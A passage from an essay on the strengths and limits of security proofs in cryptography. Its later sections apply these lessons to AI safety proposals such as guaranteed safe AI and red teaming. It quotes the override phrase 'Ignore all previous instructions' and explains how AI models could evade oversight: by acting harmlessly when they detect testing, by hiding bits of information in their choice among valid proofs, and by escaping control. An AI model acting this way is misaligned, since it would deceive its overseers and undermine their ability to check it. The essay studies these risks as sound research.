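The two accounts largely agree on the facts. The repair was small, and without it some versions were vulnerable to a known attack. Barak rightly considered the episode a good example of how definitions and proofs lead step by step to safer protocols. But it also supports the narrower warning, since the missing test was the kind of check that Krawczyk had removed because of the proof.

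### Allies and opponents of the random oracle

The camps do not divide over random oracles as one might expect. Goldreich wanted to abolish the random oracle model. He thought it was a good sanity check, but that too many people had mistaken passing it for real security. He compared the model to the bronze serpent in the Bible, which Moses made to cure snakebites and a later king destroyed because people had begun to worship it.

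Koblitz and Menezes defended the random oracle model. By the end of 2018, Google Scholar listed 300 articles with "without random oracles" in the title, and Koblitz and Menezes thought much of this work had replaced simple schemes with worse ones. One of their examples is the signature scheme that lets Bob steal Alice's prize. Another is that essentially the only pairing-based protocols known to be directly vulnerable to faults in the pairing computation are those designed to avoid random oracles. They considered it far riskier to treat an elliptic curve as an abstract group, as the Bluetooth proof did, than to assume random oracles. Real curves have structure that attackers can use.

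They also wrote that the random oracle model had failed only for "contrived protocols that have no relation to practice". Damgård had already questioned this in 2007 with an example from Jesper Buus Nielsen. To send a message m, the sender encrypts a random r with an ordinary public-key scheme and sends the ciphertext together with R(r) ⊕ m, where R is the random oracle. This looks like a natural way to encrypt m.

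Suppose an attacker records all the traffic on a network and then decides which computers to break into. A proof that this attacker learns nothing about the other computers needs a simulator that produces fake ciphertexts before it has the messages, and makes each one decrypt correctly if the attacker later obtains its key. With a random oracle R, the simulator can send an encryption of r together with a random string s, and set R(r) = m ⊕ s once it is given the message m. If s is 0110 and m turns out to be 0011, R(r) becomes 0101. A real hash function already has a fixed value at r, and Nielsen proved that no scheme in which the receiver sends nothing back can have this property without a random oracle. With a real hash function, the scheme may still hide messages from ordinary eavesdroppers, but it loses a property it had in the model, even though nobody designed it to fail.

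The 2025 attack on GKR weakened the defence more, because it produced accepted proofs of false statements in a type of system that companies had deployed. Koblitz and Menezes last updated their survey in June 2021, and their claim about contrived protocols is no longer true as written. The attack supports Goldreich's earlier warning that what is contrived in one setting may be natural in another, since GKR was supposed to be sound for every circuit it accepts.

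Their other claim has held up better. They said that proofs with random oracles had turned out no less reliable than proofs based on supposedly standard assumptions, many of which are new and complicated. The GKR attack works only against systems that can run the hash function inside the statement they are proving, which Full Domain Hash and RSA-OAEP cannot do. By contrast, several of the newer assumptions have proved false.

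### Practice-oriented provable security

In the 1990s, before Koblitz and Menezes made their criticism, Bellare and Rogaway had already accepted part of it by turning to practical schemes and explicit numbers, an approach they called practice-oriented provable security. Goldreich agreed at least about using explicit numbers. He called polynomial time a convenient convention and regretted that some people mistook it for the whole theory.

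Explicit numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Bellare had worked out how many queries his theorem for HMAC covered, so Koblitz and Menezes could check his estimate and show that it was wrong. They would have had no figure to check if the theorem had been purely asymptotic.

Neither practice-oriented nor asymptotic theorems settle what counts as evidence that a system is secure. Krawczyk argued that the evidence cannot be empirical, since no measurement or simulation shows that attacks are infeasible, and that only reasoning in a formal model can show this. Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, in an article that Koblitz and Menezes quote, answered that formal reasoning cannot show it either. A proof covers a mathematical system, and they call it a common error to speak of its guarantees "as if they are properties of real-world systems". They ask how much of what is proved about the model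 holds for the product.

Krawczyk's position also depends on experience more than he suggests in his letter. The only evidence that factoring is hard is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast method. A reduction lets cryptographers apply this evidence to a new scheme, which is an advantage over waiting decades for people to attack the scheme itself. But the reduction covers only attacks in the model. For attacks outside it, the best evidence available is people's failed attempts to break the actual product.

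### How schemes without proofs have fared

The natural test would be to compare schemes that have proofs with schemes that don't. Goldreich asserts in a footnote that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often", but gives no figures. Koblitz and Menezes list failures of schemes with proofs but do not count failures of schemes without them.

Individual cases support either side. The older RSA padding in PKCS #1 had no proof, and Bleichenbacher broke it. Damgård mentions the GSM mobile phone system, whose designers added error-correcting bits before encryption and so made the cipher much easier to break. On the other hand, the NSA proposed the signature scheme DSA without a reduction. Koblitz and Menezes wrote that a trivial change would have allowed one, then admitted that the change would have made the signatures much longer. Bad nonces have exposed DSA keys, but the basic design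 has lasted. A two-step forgery broke OCB2, which had a published proof.

A fair count of failures among schemes with and without proofs would need a list of all the schemes proposed in some period, including those that nobody attacked, and would have to separate broken designs from faulty software. Even then the result would be hard to interpret. Leading conferences expect proofs, so recent schemes without them tend to come from people outside the research community, who may be weaker designers for other reasons. Popular schemes also attract more attacks than obscure ones. If schemes with proofs failed less often, the proofs might explain only part of the difference.

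### Who pays for a wrong theorem

In his *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, Goldreich called flawed proofs unfortunate but rare, and said they show how carefully people must check proofs. That is a sensible attitude for researchers, who can publish a correction, but users may already have bought a product that relies on the flawed proof.

Errors also spread from one paper to the next. The proof for XMSS-T, a hash-based signature scheme, assumed that no output of a certain function comes from exactly one input, but for a random function, about 37% of possible outputs do. Chris Peikert noticed the mistake and showed how to repair the proof, though this could add a factor of about 2⁶⁰ to the tightness gap. By then the designers of SPHINCS+ had built on the theorem, so their security claim was also too strong, and they later corrected it.

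Daniel Bernstein has asked what protection the standardization process has against such errors. He had found one himself in a 13-year-old proof that attacking many users of Schnorr signatures at once is essentially no easier than attacking one. He proved that the result does hold if signers include their public key in the hash, and the Internet Engineering Task Force made this mandatory in the standard it was writing for these signatures. Other researchers later proved the result without the key in the hash, but under stronger assumptions. Koblitz and Menezes thought it peculiar to worry about this gap when the proofs for a single user are already very loose, but they approve of the extra input as a safety margin.

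Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, who work on both proofs and attacks, warn that engineers may take a security proof as an absolute statement, especially if researchers present it that way. When an attack outside the model then breaks the scheme, engineers may lose confidence in all such proofs. Damgård divides the responsibility between theorists and engineers. He wants theorists to help estimate the risk of using a scheme whose proof is missing or weak, instead of dismissing its use as bad practice. He thinks engineers should not use cryptography as a black box and expect a simple answer about whether it is secure.

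The 2026 dispute over verified libraries raised the same question. Bhargavan defended the code that his proofs covered, and Katz's point that a proof is always relative to a definition supports him. But few people who install such a library can read its specification.

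## What AI alignment writers draw from this record

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than their designers. Some alignment writers see cryptography as a field that replaced guesswork with proof, and they want to do the same for AI. Others think proofs about AI would match the real world even less closely than proofs about ciphers have. Neither group says much about individual cases such as OAEP or OCB2, so their writing doesn't show how well these lessons fit the record.

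### Proof as a barrier

The boldest proposal comes from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. As they put it, "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what is provably impossible". Their plan has three steps:

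1. Use AI, including neural networks that nobody understands, to discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. Have AI turn these into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people.
3. Build hardware that checks the proof and refuses to run any code without a valid one.

Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and a checker for the proof language Metamath has only 300 lines of Python. They want similar controls on drones, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI. They praise theoretical cryptography for its exact models of what an adversary can do, recommend Boneh and Shoup's textbook, and want to extend the method to physical devices.

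*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model and specification correspond to the security model in cryptography, so the guarantee, like a security theorem, holds only relative to that model.

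Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote both papers, states the goal in a form close to a security game. He wants people to design infrastructure so that "adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria", such as keeping cryptographic keys secret.

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, similarly conclude from the history of computer security that formal methods are essential when a failure would be catastrophic. Developers usually add safety training to a language model after its main training, then patch the model when someone finds a way around that training. For 22 months, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". Williams-King and colleagues compare this with memory errors in programs written in C and C++, which attackers kept exploiting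 despite decades of patches. The lasting remedies were safer languages and formal verification.

Some cryptographers have also begun to write security games for AI agents. They say that flaws in cryptographic proofs occur, but that the community now routinely finds and corrects them. The record only partly supports this, because some errors went unnoticed for more than a decade.

### The security mindset

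Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a different lesson from computer security. He illustrates a "security mindset" with a password file. An ordinary designer requires a password to log in. A more careful one also encrypts the password file, although outsiders should never be able to read it. Yudkowsky wants a designer who stores only a hash of each password, computed with a random value called a salt. Anyone who steals the file still has to guess each password separately.

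Like the safety margins that Koblitz and Menezes recommend, this design still gives some protection after one of its assumptions fails. MIRI's advice for AI includes looking for formal statements, but also presuming failure, treating exotic failures as serious bugs, and submitting designs to outside scrutiny. Yudkowsky has suggested that people with this mindset try working on alignment, though he is not very hopeful they will succeed.

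### What a proof about the physical world would need

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, illustrates what formal verification can do today with a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified the computer's design, but their proof did not cover defective transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

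Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Dickson replies that nobody can model the harm precisely enough. To predict what a new virus does to people, the model would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

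Dickson also points out that a buyer would have to confirm that the machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine. Juniper's customers had a similar problem with their certified firewalls.

Other AI safety researchers doubt that theory can do as much for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as it has for cryptography. They note that even RSA relies on the unproven assumption that factoring is hard, and that encryption does not solve the problem of keeping a private key private. One reply was that cryptographers had still greatly improved computer security by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. The history of OAEP and TLS supports both sides, since proofs helped designers find better schemes but attackers still exploited error messages and timing.

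### Attacks below the modelled layer

Omohundro accepts that a proof covers only the attacks in its model. His example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells. In densely packed chips, this can flip bits in neighbouring cells that the program has no permission to change. Attackers have used it to extract cryptographic keys. A proof about the software assumes that memory keeps the values stored in it. Rowhammer violates that assumption, so the proof is still valid but no longer describes the machine.

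In response, he proposes that engineers model the electrical effect, work out which memory access patterns cause it, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never use those patterns. He applies the same reasoning to other fields. Mechanical engineers have good models of steel beams, for example, but an adversary could tamper with the steel's manufacture, so the model would have to include that too.

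The cryptographic record supports his warning better than his remedy. The Hertzbleed and GoFetch attacks recovered keys from constant-time code, which programmers had adopted to stop earlier attacks. Each extension of the model covers attacks that people already understand. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Intel's SGX, which protects sensitive computations from the rest of a machine, as an existing step towards secure hardware. The TEE.fail attack later defeated protections of this kind.

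The same problem affects Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from Gödel's completeness theorem. They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, a safety property that has no proof must have some way to be violated, which a powerful AI may find. The argument is correct for a complete mathematical description of the computer. But a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to find, and Rowhammer can break a machine whose digital description is provably safe.

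### True bounds that guarantee nothing

A safety guarantee for AI may be a bound on a probability, and like the bounds for Full Domain Hash and HMAC, it can be true but useless. Omohundro illustrates this with interval arithmetic, which bounds the result of a calculation. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and the calculation is x − x. The method treats the two copies of x as unrelated numbers, so it reports a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct, but the answer is always 0. In a neural network with millions of such steps, the ranges can become so wide that they exclude nothing.

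Omohundro expects advanced AI provers to find much tighter bounds. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* finds it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind are feasible.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues measured how the length of a proof affects the strength of its bound on a model's accuracy. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They compared 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for models trained from 151 random starting points. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which gives an excellent bound, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. Shorter proofs rely on an explanation of how the network works, and more faithful explanations gave better bounds. But every network contained small irregularities that no explanation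 covered, and allowing for all of them weakened the bounds.

Even with a good explanation, the computation a proof required grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. At a cubic rate, a network 100 times as wide would take a million times as much computation to verify. One specialist who promotes formal methods for AI security considers this roughly a negative result. He no longer expects proofs about the learned network to work in time, and wants to verify the ordinary software around it instead.

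### Faulty proofs and faulty specifications

Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AGI cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. That depends on the checker being sound, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean showed. Their plan partly accounts for this danger, because people keep control of the checker and a 300-line checker has less room for bugs. AI can also help find errors, as it did with the proof for SNARGs.

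A sound checker would still accept a valid proof of the wrong specification, like the ones Kobeissi reported for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave specification to humans, with AGI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. People would then rely on an AI's advice where the checker cannot catch a mistake, which seems a serious weakness in a plan for controlling untrusted AI.

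### Time and public attack

Confidence in the hardness assumptions behind RSA and Classic McEliece comes from decades of failed attacks, and the break of SIKE showed that eleven years without a successful attack may not be enough.

Alignment researchers have proposed their own version of this testing. Paul Christiano suggested giving a "red team" access to a trained system to look for situations in which the system would fail disastrously. Developers would use each failure the team found in further training, until the team could find no more. But Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that red teams miss some flaws that users find after release. Developers also replace their leading models within months, so no model gets nearly as much scrutiny as RSA has had.

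Williams-King and colleagues also point out that an AI model could detect that it is being tested and behave harmlessly, as some malicious programs do. These programs look for signs that they are running on an analyst's test machine, such as an unusually small hard drive. Factoring doesn't pose this problem because it is equally hard whether or not anyone is watching.

The importance of scrutiny was already in dispute in 1979, when Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, discussing and reusing it, and that nobody would do this for long proofs about programs. Omohundro thinks their article set computer science back by decades. DeMillo and Lipton later discovered, with Dan Boneh, that a single faulty RSA signature can reveal the private key.

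### Where AI differs from cryptography

Cryptographers can usually replace a broken encryption scheme. ISO moved to withdraw OCB2, and the designers of TLS 1.3 dropped the modes that attackers had exploited. Replacing a scheme does not protect old traffic that an attacker may have recorded, but cryptographers survive each failure and learn from it. Williams-King and colleagues warn, however, that a failure in the safety mechanism of a superintelligent AI could harm all of humanity. Developers can learn from failures of weaker systems, but only if the stronger ones fail in similar ways.

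Cryptographic goals are also easier to state than goals for AI. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the referee can immediately tell whether the attacker has guessed right. The cryptographers who write security games for AI use a test that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable, but they concede that no algorithm can define what is correct or useful in general. For example, if a user asks when the next meeting is, the answer "after your current one" is correct but doesn't help the user.

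Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier goals. For instance, they think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But even simple goals can be incomplete. The standard definition of a secure signature, for example, did not rule out the theft of the lottery ticket.

The most important difference may be that the AI system itself could be the attacker. Omohundro expects powerful AI adversaries to look for weaknesses in engineers' models, including their models of physics. Cryptographers already assume an intelligent attacker, but the cipher they design has no goals of its own. An AI that must submit proofs can choose among valid answers. If 1,024 programs meet the specification, its choice can carry ten bits of hidden information. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have discussed ways to limit such hidden messages and expect to reduce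 the risk to an acceptable level. One critic answered that this is not the assurance he wants from something called "guaranteed safe".

Hardness assumptions can also break. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware would check digital signatures before allowing an action, which assumes that forging a signature is infeasible. Nobody has proved this. The evidence is that human researchers have failed to do it, which is weaker evidence that an AI much better at mathematics would fail too. A proof that a program meets its specification avoids this problem if it uses no hardness assumption, but a system that combines the program with digital signatures still has it.

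### The advocates' replies

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson had written that advocates mostly want proofs of a zero failure rate. Defenders of the 2024 paper call this unfair, because the paper also accepts probability bounds and verifiers that offer less than a formal proof. Dickson's objection fits *Provably safe systems* better, since that paper describes guarantees that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

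Omohundro's design leaves the large neural network itself unverified. The network can run any computation, but it must produce a simpler program or control policy, along with a proof that the program or policy meets the safety requirements. A gatekeeper checks the proof before any action is taken. For DNA synthesis, the gatekeeper would only compare the sequence with a list that a biosafety board had approved, without predicting the sequence's effects.

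An approved list is a good answer to the objection about simulating human bodies, because membership of a list is easy to specify. The board has to make the hard judgement instead, and the machine can make nothing new until the board approves it. The proof would also have to show that nobody can bypass the gatekeeper, which brings back the problem of physical attacks.

Omohundro also argues that critics have the burden of proof backwards. He thinks a complex system without a proof of safety probably has flaws, and that powerful AI will find them. The record gives this view some support, since attackers have found flaws in many systems without proofs, though they have also found them in many systems that had proofs.

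Some people who work on formal methods take a more modest position and treat verification as one layer of defence among several. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the real world. They want to use AI to verify essential software such as SSH, so that an AI system that escapes its developers' control would have less to exploit. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of verified software, but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He thinks developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

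### Research programmes in 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depended on AI becoming much better at writing proofs, which has happened. They also conceded that turning an AI's knowledge into verifiable code might require AGI, in which case the method could arrive too late. Better theorem proving does not remove this concern, because someone still has to supply the world model and the specification.

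The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple led. Its original plan included a team to develop a general-purpose process for using advanced AI with such guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it had abandoned the selection of that team. It broadened the other main part of the programme, which had focused on control systems for physical machinery, into a set of tools for mathematical assurance in many fields. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* lists software verification, hardware security and scientific modelling among the possible applications.

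ARIA now lists Dalrymple as a technical advisor. According to its 2026 update, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. This focus moves the programme towards problems where engineers can write exact specifications, and where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both think formal verification is useful, though it does not prove the critics right about the original plan.
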